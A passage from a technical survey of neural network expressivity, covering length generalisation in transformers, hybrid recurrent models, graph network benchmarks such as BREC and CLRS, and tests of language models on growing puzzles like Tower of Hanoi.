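| Yang and colleagues, 100 regular languages | From 10,000 to 100,000 training strings | The same split between languages that extended and languages that did not |
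| Delétang and colleagues, 15 tasks | Fresh training examples throughout, instead of a fixed set | Transformers still failed on most tasks |
| McLeish and colleagues, addition | About ten times fewer parameters, by repeating one layer 16 times | Better accuracy on longer numbers |

More layers or more examples of the same kind did not help in the first three cases, and fewer parameters helped in the last. McLeish and colleagues got their best results with Abacus embeddings by running a block of eight layers twice, which made half as many errors as a network with 16 different layers. Repeating layers favours methods that repeat the same step, as column addition does.

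Most of the networks in these experiments were thousands of times smaller than working language models, so the results do not establish hard limits on what scaling can achieve, though Delétang and colleagues thought theirs might imply such limits. Bai and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which a language model with two billion parameters learned multiplication to 95 per cent accuracy. They count this as a failure to master the task, but it is far better than 1 per cent. That model differed from theirs in more than size, so the comparison does not show which difference mattered. Qiu and colleagues raised accuracy on five-digit multiplication from 0 to 99.9 per cent with changes that included more depth, a different digit order and a different choice of training examples.

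The kind of data can matter more than the amount. Hou and colleagues describe an experiment by Jelassi and colleagues, who trained a network to multiply five-digit numbers by three-digit numbers. After they added a few examples with 35-digit numbers, the network could multiply other 35-digit numbers. More short examples would have contained no information about how the task looks at 35 digits.

### Transformers with recurrent layers

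If transformers are bad at tracking a changing state and recurrent networks are good at it, a network with both kinds of layer might do better than either. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, tested this idea in small networks and in a language model with seven billion parameters. They used a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a matrix *S* as its memory and updates it at each token *t*:

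$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - 2\beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + v_t k_t^\top$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix, α and β are numbers between 0 and 1, and *k* and *v* are vectors that the layer computes from the token. The factor of 2 lets the update swap two entries of the memory. If *k* is (1, −1)/√2 and α and β are close to 1, (3, 7) becomes (7, 3). Without the factor of 2, the update would average the entries, giving (5, 5), and their order would be lost. A sequence of swaps can produce any rearrangement of five objects.

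A recurrent layer's memory has a fixed size, so it cannot store an arbitrarily long input, whereas attention can look up any part of the input. Merrill and colleagues designed a task, state-based recall, that requires both tracking changing values and looking up part of the input. The input is a list of bits and five variables that each point to a place in the list, followed by a series of swaps that exchange the variables' values. The model must output the bit that the first variable points to after the swaps. The researchers proved that a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers that switches layer type once can solve this task at every input length. Recurrent layers alone cannot, and neither can a transformer if TC0 and NC1 differ. With polynomially many padding tokens, hybrids can solve every problem in NC1.

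In experiments with small networks, the transformer's accuracy at tracking swaps fell quickly as the number of swaps grew, while the recurrent network and the hybrid stayed close to perfect. Only the recurrent network failed to look up bits in long lists, and only the hybrid did well on the combined task. The results match the theory, but the transformer's early failure is not direct evidence for the theorem. A network with ten suitable layers could in principle track about 1,000 swaps by merging rearrangements in pairs, so the transformer's quick drop in accuracy more likely reflects the method it learned in training.

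For the large comparison, Merrill and colleagues started from Olmo 3, a transformer from the Allen Institute for AI, and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. It also did better on long documents, scoring 76.9 on the RULER benchmark at 64,000 tokens against the transformer's 70.9 when both used the same method for extending the context. But the replaced layers could attend only to the last 4,096 tokens, so some of that gain may come from removing this limit rather than from better state tracking.

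The programming results fit the theory poorly, though program execution is its main example. After the main stage of training, the hybrid scored 17.1 on code and the transformer scored 19.6. After a further stage, the hybrid led slightly, 32.9 to 32.1, but this stage also used somewhat different data and settings. *M²RNN* (Mishra, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses recurrent layers with nonlinear updates. These layers tracked states perfectly on sequences longer than any in training, and hybrids built from them predicted text slightly better than hybrids with Gated DeltaNet.

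*Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) compared the probabilities that the Olmo hybrid and a transformer gave to each token of the same texts, to find where the hybrid's advantage comes from. On average, the hybrid gave the correct word about 3.9 per cent more probability when it was a noun, main verb, adjective or adverb, and 2.4 per cent more when it was a grammatical word such as "the" or "of". The advantage almost vanished when the token continued a phrase from earlier in the text, which attention can copy. It was also smaller for closing brackets than for opening ones.

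Li and Merrill also wrote artificial test passages. In some, two people of different genders have different jobs, and after up to 1,024 tokens the model has to choose the pronoun for one of the jobs. The hybrid did better on these and on a similar test about which object has which property, while the transformer did better at closing brackets. Li and Merrill hypothesize that recurrent layers help a model keep track of who and what a text is about. The passages state each fact once and never change it, so a single lookup can answer the question, and the proved limit on tracking long sequences of changes does not apply.

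## Experiments on graph networks

Some limits of message-passing networks involve graphs small enough to test directly, such as a ring of six nodes and a pair of separate triangles. These tests show whether a stronger design overcomes the limit after training, but not whether the limit matters for molecules or road maps, which depends on the graphs and the property to predict.

### Four hundred pairs of graphs

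*An Empirical Study of Realized GNN Expressiveness* (Wang and Zhang, 2023) introduces BREC, a set of 400 pairs of different graphs that the WL test cannot tell apart. The graphs have 10 to 198 nodes and belong to four families. The 60 basic pairs are small and irregular. In the 140 regular pairs, all nodes have the same number of neighbours, and the stronger test that colours pairs of nodes also fails on 90 of these pairs. The 100 extension pairs lie between the two tests in difficulty. The last 100 use the construction by Cai, Fürer and Immerman (CFI), which can produce, for any fixed level of the WL hierarchy, a pair of graphs that the level cannot tell apart.

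Wang and Zhang train a separate network on each pair of graphs, with a loss that pushes the two output vectors apart. Rounding errors can make the outputs differ even when the network cannot distinguish the graphs, so Wang and Zhang renumber the nodes many times and test whether the difference between the outputs is statistically reliable. As a control, they run the same test on renumbered copies of a single graph, where it should find no difference.

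In *FloydNet*, Yu, Zeng and Ye (2026) ran the test on a network that keeps a state for every ordered pair of nodes and updates these states with attention. Larger versions keep states for groups of three or four nodes. The table shows how many graph pairs each method separated.

| Method | Basic (60) | Regular (140) | Extension (100) | CFI (100) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain message passing (GIN) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
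| Graphormer, a graph transformer | 16 | 12 | 41 | 10 | 19.8% |
| PPGN, states for pairs of nodes | 60 | 50 | 100 | 23 | 58.2% |
| I²-GNN, message passing on marked subgraphs | 60 | 100 | 100 | 21 | 70.2% |
| Colouring pairs of nodes, the test itself | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 67.5% |
| FloydNet | 60 | 50 | 100 | 60 | 67.5% |
| FloydNet, groups of three | 60 | 140 | 100 | 80 | 95.0% |
| FloydNet, groups of four | 60 | 140 | 100 | 99 | 99.8% |

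The experiments match the limits that the proofs predict. GIN separated none of the graph pairs, and FloydNet separated exactly the same pairs as the colouring test that bounds it. A network can also fall short of its bound. PPGN can in theory match the same colouring test, but it separated only 23 of the 60 CFI pairs that the test separates. Wang and Zhang also found that extra layers or larger subgraphs did not always help.

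The highest scores take a lot of computation, because a graph with 198 nodes has 1.5 billion ordered groups of four nodes. Precomputed features take less. *Understanding Truncated Positional Encodings for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) used two kinds, one of them based on the effective resistance between nodes, and found that a single message-passing layer could then separate most of the BREC pairs that only the basic WL test fails to separate.

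Each network trains on the pair it must separate, so BREC does not test whether the network can apply what it learned to new graphs. The pairs are also chosen to be hard, so a score of zero does not imply poor results on ordinary data.

### The tree task

*On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications* (Alon and Yahav, 2020) introduces a task designed to expose over-squashing, the loss of information when many messages must fit into one node's vector. The graph is a binary tree whose edges all point towards the root. Each leaf has a letter and a different number of blue neighbours, and the network must output the letter of the leaf that has as many blue neighbours as the root. The letters and numbers change from graph to graph, so the network has to bring information from every leaf to the root before it can choose.

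Alon and Yahav measured accuracy on the training graphs, so a low score means that the network could not fit even the examples it had seen. They used vectors of 32 numbers and one more layer than the depth of the tree, so information from every leaf could reach the root. At depth 3, all four designs they tested scored 100 per cent. At depth 4, GAT, which uses attention, and GGNN, which uses gated updates, still scored 100 per cent, but GIN scored less and GCN only 70 per cent. At depth 5, no design scored 100 per cent.

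Attention helps because the root can ignore the branch without the right leaf, so the vector needs to hold only half as much information. GCN and GIN add up both branches before they use the root's own number.

One can also count how much the vector must hold. A tree of depth *r* has 2ʳ leaves, and if the order of neighbouring branches doesn't matter, the number of different cases is

$$\frac{(2^r)!}{2^{\,2^r-1}}$$

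At depth 4, it takes about 29 bits to distinguish them, which fit into a single 32-bit number. At depth 5, it takes 87 bits, or three numbers. A vector of 32 numbers is large enough up to depth 7, so vector size does not explain why GCN failed at depth 4. Even vectors of 512 numbers worked only up to depth 7, where 19 numbers would be enough in principle. Most of the failures in the tree task therefore come from training rather than vector size, although the same count proves that any fixed width must fail on deep enough trees.

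Alon and Yahav then looked for the effect in real data. They took networks that another researcher had tuned and changed only the last layer, so that every node received messages from every other node. On QM9, a set of about 130,000 small molecules with 13 chemical properties to predict, this cut the error by an average of 42 per cent across six network designs. Doubling the width cut it by only 5.5 per cent. Longer reach does not explain the gain, because the original networks already had enough layers to carry information between any two atoms in at least 90 per cent of the molecules, and networks with ten layers did no better. Connecting all nodes in every layer, which discards the molecule's structure, raised the error by 1,500 per cent.

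The gains were uneven. For one design, the error in several energies fell by more than half, but the error in the dipole moment fell only from 2.64 to 2.54. The dipole moment depends on how charge is spread over the whole molecule, so over-squashing should affect it too. The new layer may therefore also have helped for other reasons. *Position: Don't be Afraid of Over-Smoothing And Over-Squashing* (2026) reports experiments in which reducing over-squashing brought no consistent gain in accuracy, and questions whether the problem matters in practice.

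### Molecules, proteins and social networks

The carefully built pairs of graphs on which the WL test fails may be rare in practice. Zopf (2022), in *1-WL Expressiveness Is (Almost) All You Need*, ran the test on 11 popular datasets and counted how many of the different graphs it could identify. Zopf then calculated the highest accuracy that any network bound by the test could reach, by grouping the graphs that the test cannot tell apart and giving each group its most common label.

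| Dataset | Graphs | Identified after one round | Identified after three rounds | Highest possible accuracy after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG (molecules) | 188 | 32.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| NCI1 (molecules) | 4,110 | 94.2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 600 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PROTEINS | 1,113 | 100% | 100% | 99.7% |
| COLLAB (collaborations) | 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
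| IMDB-M (film casts) | 1,500 | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| REDDIT-B (discussions) | 2,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ceiling for IMDB-M is low because only 19 per cent of its graphs are unique and many identical graphs have different labels. A network more powerful than the WL test would meet the same ceiling. Even without atom types, the ceiling on NCI1 is 85.2 per cent after one round and 99.2 per cent after two.

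Real scores are far below these ceilings. In 2020 Federico Errica and colleagues compared several graph networks using the same data splits and tuning procedure, a setup Alon and Yahav later reused. GIN, the best network on NCI1, scored 80.0 per cent, about 20 points below the ceiling. On ENZYMES it scored 59.6 per cent, about 40 points below. The WL limit can explain almost none of these gaps, which must come from what the networks learn from a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

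A baseline that ignored the edges scored 65.2 per cent on ENZYMES, more than any of the graph networks. The edges clearly helped on NCI1, where the same baseline scored only 69.8. GIN also beat GraphSAGE by four points on NCI1, which fits the theory, since GIN's sums preserve more information than GraphSAGE's averages. But the two designs differ in other ways that may also explain the gap. With Alon and Yahav's fully connected last layer, GIN rose to 81.5 on NCI1 and 67.7 on ENZYMES. Scores on ENZYMES varied by about five points between runs, so GIN's lead of 2.5 points there is only weak evidence that it does better than the baseline.

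Zopf concludes that the limited expressivity of message passing does not reduce its accuracy in practice. This holds for the datasets in the study, but a network can identify a graph without learning its properties. It can memorise a label for every colour pattern and still be unable to count rings in a new molecule. For counting cycles in whole graphs, Yu and colleagues report errors between 0.146 and 0.358 for message passing and at most 0.001 for FloydNet.

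Ring counts matter in ZINC, a standard set of molecules, because the quantity to predict includes a penalty for large rings. In the smaller version of ZINC, the average error was 0.138 for message passing, 0.110 for a subgraph network, 0.081 for Graphormer and 0.058 for FloydNet. In the larger version, more training data narrowed the gap, with message passing reaching 0.030 and FloydNet 0.016. The models were not all tuned the same way, but the order of their scores agrees with the counting results.

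### The Long Range Graph Benchmark

In 2022, Dwivedi and colleagues published the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a set of five real tasks that depend on distant nodes. Two of them concern peptides, which are chain-like molecules. On one, Yu and colleagues list an average precision of 0.593 for a GCN, which uses message passing, and 0.654 for GPS, a graph transformer. On the other, they list errors of 0.350 for the GCN and 0.250 for GPS. Graph transformers seemed to have solved a problem that message passing could not.

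Jan Tönshoff and colleagues tested this in 2023 by retuning the message-passing baselines. They found that poor settings had exaggerated the gap, which vanished on several datasets after basic tuning. They also found a fault in the metric for PCQM-Contact, the task of predicting which atoms lie close together in space.

The table by Yu and colleagues uses scores from before the reassessment, so it overstates how much worse message passing does. FloydNet scored 0.622 and 0.261 on the peptide tasks, worse than GPS on both. Its training error kept falling while its error on held-out graphs rose, which suggests overfitting. It did much better than the other networks in the table on PCQM-Contact and on COCO-SP, a task about image regions. Distance and expressivity alone therefore do not predict which design scores best on this benchmark, and tuning can matter as much as either.

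### Algorithms on larger inputs

The CLRS benchmark tests length generalisation on 30 algorithms from the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*, including sorting, string matching and shortest paths. Networks train on inputs of at most 16 items, and the standard test uses 64. The training data can include hints, which are the algorithm's intermediate states.

*The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (2022) compared five designs. The best scored 99.9 per cent on breadth-first search and 93.0 on the Bellman–Ford method for shortest paths, but 65.2 on finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum (maximum subarray), and 3.9 on simple string matching. The network that scored 3.9 had been perfect on validation problems of the training size. Later networks did much better, as the percentages for 64 items show:

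| Algorithm | Triplet-GMPNN (2022) | G-ForgetNet (2024) | FloydNet (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Bellman–Ford | 97.4 | 99.2 | 100.0 |
| Depth-first search | 100.0 | 74.3 | 100.0 |
| Articulation points | 91.0 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| Strongly connected components | 43.4 | 53.5 | 90.1 |
| Floyd–Warshall | 48.5 | 56.3 | 96.2 |
| Simple string matching | 78.7 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
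| Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching | 19.5 | 12.5 | 99.4 |
| Heapsort | 49.1 | 57.5 | 100.0 |
| Quickselect | 0.5 | 6.3 | 80.3 |
| Maximum subarray | 76.4 | 79.0 | 86.2 |
| Optimal search tree | 73.8 | 83.6 | 82.9 |
| Average of all 30 | 80.0 | 82.9 | 96.6 |

Hints raised FloydNet's score on depth-first search from 75.1 to 100 per cent, but lowered its score on binary search from 94.5 to 24.7 per cent. Ten of its 30 published scores come from networks trained with hints.

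Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, improved the average to 97.04 per cent without hints, using a separate small network for each algorithm. A single network for all 30 algorithms averaged 97.20. FloydNet averages 94.81 without hints. Like FloydNet, Mohsenvand's network keeps a state for every pair of nodes, but it repeats one block of 146,552 parameters, about 1/500 as many as a 32-layer FloydNet. Mohsenvand's weakest result was on depth-first search, where the separate network scored 73.0 per cent and the shared one 79.6.

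These averages score each output separately, such as the parent of each node on a shortest path, so a high average can hide mistakes in many of the graphs. *Tackling GNARLy Problems* (2025) notes that earlier networks had high accuracy per node but poor accuracy per graph on Bellman–Ford and on Prim's method for spanning trees.

A different approach is to make errors impossible by design. The networks in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) use hard attention and can only move between a finite number of states. They reached perfect scores on several algorithms and are guaranteed to be right on any test data. But they learn the states from hints. Without hints, according to Mohsenvand, the same approach labelled only 79 per cent of nodes correctly in breadth-first search on 64-node graphs.

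### Longer paths than the test contains

The standard test uses larger graphs than the training data, but not much deeper ones. Mohsenvand found that its Bellman–Ford answers are only four to seven edges deep, so a network that follows paths for a fixed short distance can score as well as one that follows them to the end. On a map of 250 towns, where the farthest town is 63 roads from the start, the pair network that did well on CLRS predicted the right parent for 58, 27 and 137 towns in three training runs.

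The network carries real numbers from one repetition to the next, and small errors build up. Mohsenvand's alternative, which he calls cold attention, counts how many intermediate nodes pass two yes-or-no tests and carries forward only comparisons between such counts. It rebuilds its state from the input and these comparisons in every repetition. It named all 250 parents correctly in each of three runs. The comparison between the two networks favours cold attention, though, because Mohsenvand built the rule for adding up road lengths into it.

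A simpler experiment isolates the effect of soft attention. Networks trained on sets of at most 16 items learned to find the item with the highest priority. A network that counts with hard tests was right on at least 99.95 per cent of sets of every size up to 16,384, in all ten runs. With soft counting, the same design's accuracy fell to 42 per cent at 4,096 items. When Mohsenvand replaced the soft counting with hard counting after training, without changing any weights, accuracy rose to at least 99.96 per cent. Training had found the right comparisons, but soft counting made the results less accurate as the sets grew.

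Mohsenvand also tested a limit on networks that keep states for pairs of items. Whatever its weights, such a network cannot decide in general whether a set of equations has a solution when each equation says that the sum of three bits is odd or even. Given a solvable and an unsolvable set built to look alike, the network produced the same output for both under each of 20 random settings of its weights.

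For 2-SAT, where every clause has only two variables, the theory predicts that such a network can succeed with only one more repetition each time the chain of implications doubles in length. After training on at most 16 variables, the network solved every test problem with 500 variables in two runs and missed one problem in the third. It needed 10 to 12 repetitions for chains of 256 to 511 implications. But when Mohsenvand allowed more repetitions in training than the network needed, it learned a different rule that stopped working at about 24 to 31 implications.

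The order in which depth-first search visits nodes is P-complete to compute, so the search cannot use the doubling shortcut unless every problem in P has a fast parallel method. The cold network was right on every graph of 64, 96 and 128 nodes when it ran one repetition per node. FloydNet, which has a fixed number of layers, was trained on graphs of 16 nodes and tested on random graphs of 160. It scored 60.6 per cent on depth-first search, 100 per cent on breadth-first search and 99.3 per cent on Dijkstra's method for shortest paths.

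### More layers, parameters and data

More training data raised FloydNet's average score on the CLRS benchmark from 90.1 per cent with the fixed training set to 96.6 per cent with an unlimited supply of fresh examples. Its score on Knuth–Morris–Pratt string matching rose from 27.4 to 99.4 per cent. Its score on quickselect did not improve, falling from 83.7 to 80.3 per cent, which is within the variation between runs.

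The kind of training example matters too. Mohsenvand's cold network scored 90.0 per cent on strongly connected components, which are groups of nodes that can all reach one another. Most mistakes involved groups with edges coming in from outside at several nodes, and small random graphs rarely contain such groups. Training on graphs designed to contain them raised the score to 98.2 per cent. Automatically adding small graphs on which several trained networks disagreed raised it from 90.0 to 97.1 per cent.

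Yu and colleagues tested the effect of scale most directly on the travelling salesperson problem, the search for the shortest tour through a set of points. They trained FloydNet on problems with up to 100 points and tested it on those with 101 to 200, with random distances between points. Performance on the larger problems improved with more data and as the number of layers rose from one to 96, which gave the network 213 million parameters. With ten attempts per problem, FloydNet found an optimal tour 99.8 per cent of the time, against 38.8 per cent for Linkern, a standard heuristic program.

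The gap is smaller when measured by tour length, because at 200 points Linkern's tours were only about 0.3 per cent longer than the best. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, but NP-hardness describes the worst case as problems grow without limit, and random problems of this size need not be hard. FloydNet's computation also grows with the cube of the number of points, so much larger problems require far more of it.

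As the models grew, the share of problems they solved optimally rose from 0 to 96 per cent, while a score based on individual edges stayed above 90 per cent throughout. Reporting only the edge score would have hidden most of the gain from scale.

Graph transformers gained less from their wider reach alone. On CLRS, two transformer designs averaged 66.2 and 80.1 per cent, no better than Triplet-GMPNN and G-ForgetNet. The large jump in scores came later, from networks with states for pairs of nodes. Mohsenvand's small network shows that the jump does not require many more parameters.

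Researchers hope that one network pretrained on a large collection of graphs could adapt to many tasks, as language models do. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) reviewed 12 application areas and judged the evidence that such models are a real break from task-specific networks "suggestive rather than settled". It also found that the designs at the top of public leaderboards seldom reach practical use.

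### Whether the benchmarks can settle the question

Maya Bechler-Speicher and colleagues argued in 2025 that poor benchmarks are holding back graph learning and have prevented the development of useful general-purpose graph models. They object that researchers concentrate on two-dimensional molecular graphs instead of areas such as chip design, relational databases and combinatorial optimisation. They also criticise datasets whose graphs represent the underlying problem badly, and inconsistent evaluation methods that reward overfitting.

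The results on ENZYMES and IMDB-M support part of this criticism. If a baseline without edges beats the graph networks, or identical graphs have different labels, leaderboard scores cannot show whether expressivity or scale helps. The reassessment of the long-range benchmark shows the same weakness in newer data.

*GraphBench* (2025), a newer collection that addresses some of these complaints, includes large datasets for seven algorithmic tasks on graphs. It points out that CLRS has no regression tasks, in which the network must predict a number, and ties each task to a particular algorithm. That restriction matters for depth-first search, where many search trees are valid but CLRS accepts only the one the textbook's procedure produces.

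## Tests of large language models on problems that grow

Researchers test where working language models fail by making one puzzle or calculation steadily longer and recording how accuracy changes. These tests show where a model fails but do not by themselves explain why.

### Multiplication in 2023

Dziri, Lu and colleagues popularised the method with *Faith and Fate* (2023). They tested GPT models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a textbook optimisation problem, and found that accuracy fell steeply as the problems needed more intermediate results. They suggested that the models matched parts of each problem to their training data instead of carrying out the whole procedure, and that small errors at each step were bound to add up.

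Marcus (2023), in *Math is hard*, argued that large language models generalise by similarity to their training examples and never learn the procedure for multiplication. He based this on MathGLM, a two-billion-parameter model trained on 50 million arithmetic examples. It got 85 per cent of five-digit multiplications right, against 5 per cent for ChatGPT, but its accuracy fell as the numbers got longer. A model that had learned the procedure but made occasional errors would also do worse on longer numbers, so the decline alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

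### Four puzzles from Apple

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles of adjustable size. They checked every move with a simulator.

| Puzzle | Goal | Shortest solution | Typical point of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks from one of three pegs to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 moves | 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
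| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a row with one free square | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their agents across a river; no actor may be with another agent unless their own is present | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Depends on the arrangement | Varied widely |

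The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. Their accuracy was high on small puzzles and fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Near that size, the models also began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had tokens left. Adding the solution algorithm to the prompt for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches may face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

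Lawsen (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. Six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat for three, yet the test counted every such attempt as a failure. Lawsen, who credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, also objected to how long the answers had to be. A Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for roughly 12 disks, and some models stopped early to keep their answers short. When Lawsen instead asked for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, the models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, although the number of trials was small.

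However, Lawsen concedes that the collapse came well before the output limit, so the limit does not explain it. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible puzzles and the largest towers. They also pointed out that the first wrong move came early, around move 40 of 255 for eight disks and usually within the first 100 of 1,023 for ten. A model that merely ran out of space would make no mistakes before it stopped.

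Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran two of the puzzles on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. For Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Shorter requests remove the output limit, but the model still has to get all 255 moves right to solve eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, struggling from four disks and often making legal moves back and forth.

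When tested only on solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model reliably solved cases with 100 actor-agent pairs and a boat for four. Repeating one simple pattern solves these cases. Two pairs cross, then one pair brings the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout, and 100 pairs take 197 crossings. A boat for three cannot hold two pairs, so the solver has to search for a safe way to split them up. The model did worst on four and five pairs with a boat for three. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of how hard a puzzle is.

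### How small errors add up

Tower of Hanoi is hard for another reason, which is that a single wrong move spoils the answer. Suppose a model gets each move right with probability 99.9 per cent, whatever happened before. For ten disks its chance of a flawless solution is

$$0.999^{1023} \approx 0.36$$

The table gives the same calculation for other sizes and other levels of accuracy per move.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
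|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | Practically 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success. If a model gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, its chance of solving the whole puzzle is 77 per cent with eight disks, 60 with nine, 36 with ten, 13 with eleven and 2 with twelve. On a graph of success against the number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, although the model is equally reliable at every move.

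*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles. The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones, often by more than 50 per cent. The paper defines the collapse point as the point where accuracy falls fastest. Utsho and colleagues expect accuracy to decline gradually in a model that really reasons and abruptly in one that relies on patterns. But every falling curve has a steepest point, and if a model follows the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi with 99.9 per cent accuracy on each move, its success rate falls by 24 percentage points between nine and ten disks. The shape of the curve therefore cannot distinguish the two kinds of model.

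These appear to be the newest models in any published test of this type. Stronger models have come out since, so we don't know how large a tower the best models of late 2026 can solve unaided.

Each move must have become less reliable as the puzzles grew, because a constant error rate does not fully explain the results either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk tower almost every time. If that means 95 per cent of attempts, it made about one mistake in 600 moves, and at that rate only 6 per cent of its attempts at larger towers would go wrong within the first 40 moves. With eight disks, though, it typically failed around move 40. It also got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

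Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models make errors more often as a task goes on partly because earlier mistakes lead to new ones. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named words one after another and asked for the running total. The prompt contained all the numbers, so the models only had to look them up and add. Accuracy fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier answers. Larger models were just as susceptible to the effect of earlier mistakes, but models that reasoned before answering were not.

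If every step succeeds with probability *p*, a model completes *H* steps without a mistake half of the time when

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99 per cent it is 6,931, so a gain of less than one percentage point can make the manageable task ten times as long. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same architecture but was trained to reason at length, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100, which corresponds to about one error in 3,000 steps. The two DeepSeek results show that models with the same architecture can manage very different numbers of steps, depending on their training and on how many tokens they write.

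### A puzzle that needs no memory

Tower of Hanoi is a particularly bad test of expressivity, because a model can work out each move from the move's number alone. If the disks are numbered from 0, starting with the smallest, the disk that moves is the one whose number equals the count of zeros at the end of the move's number in binary. Each disk goes round the pegs in a fixed order, so its position depends only on how many times it has moved.

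Suppose a Tower of Hanoi puzzle has ten disks, numbered from 0 for the smallest, that start on peg 0 and have to reach peg 1. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, which ends in two zeros, so disk 2 moves. Disk 2 moves at steps 4, 12, 20 and so on, so it has moved once before. It cycles through pegs 0, 2 and 1 in that order, so at move 12 it goes from peg 2 to peg 1. The calculation doesn't use the positions of the other disks or a record of the previous moves.

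*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) includes a test that gives this rule in the prompt, shuffles the labels of ten disks so that a memorised list of moves will not fit, and asks for the first 30 moves. A model may also solve the puzzle by writing down the position after every move, and the theorems on chains of thought cover that method. None of the proved limits therefore prevents a transformer from solving Tower of Hanoi. The failures must come from the procedure the model learned in training or from errors in carrying it out.

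The other puzzles are more complicated. Finding the shortest solution in Blocks World is NP-hard, and Lawsen noted that the prompt asked for the shortest solution although the checker accepted any correct one. But the models failed on cases small enough for an ordinary search program to solve quickly.

### Data structures

*Can LLMs Reason Structurally?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a more varied test built from 20 data structures, the standard ways programs organise information. The model receives a series of operations and must give the final result. In a queue, for example, items join at the back and leave from the front, so adding 49, adding 85 and removing one item leaves 85. The longest problems have 21 to 30 items or operations. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the 13 models.

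| Data structure | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queue | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Priority queue | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Binary search tree | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Red-black tree (rebalances itself after changes) | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| K-D heap (orders points with several coordinates) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Average of all structures | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

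GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.46, on a harder set with longer inputs and more complex structures. It ran at medium reasoning effort, so it might be able to score higher.

Length explains only part of the results. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were perfect or nearly perfect on queues, including the longest ones, but poor on K-D heaps even when the inputs were short. He et al. found one cause by changing the tie-breaking rule in the heap task. The accuracy of o4-mini fell by more than 0.40 because it kept using the rule it had apparently learned in training instead of the one in the prompt. This is a failure to follow instructions rather than a limit on what the architecture can compute, since such a limit would not depend on which of two easy tie-breaking rules the task uses.

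### A claimed ceiling at 19 to 31 steps

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argue that the architecture sets a limit. In their main task, a model must rearrange 8, 12 or 16 items from one order into another by swapping neighbours. To turn 3 1 2 into 1 2 3, it can swap the first two items and then the last two. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, and a model's horizon is the depth at which its accuracy falls to one half. Twelve models had horizons between 19 and 31. GPT-4o solved 78 per cent of problems at depth 10 and 34 per cent at depth 30.

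The models did far better when they could call a solver. The table gives results for depths above 20.

| Model | Alone | With a solver | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 76% | 19 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 18% | 78% | 20 |
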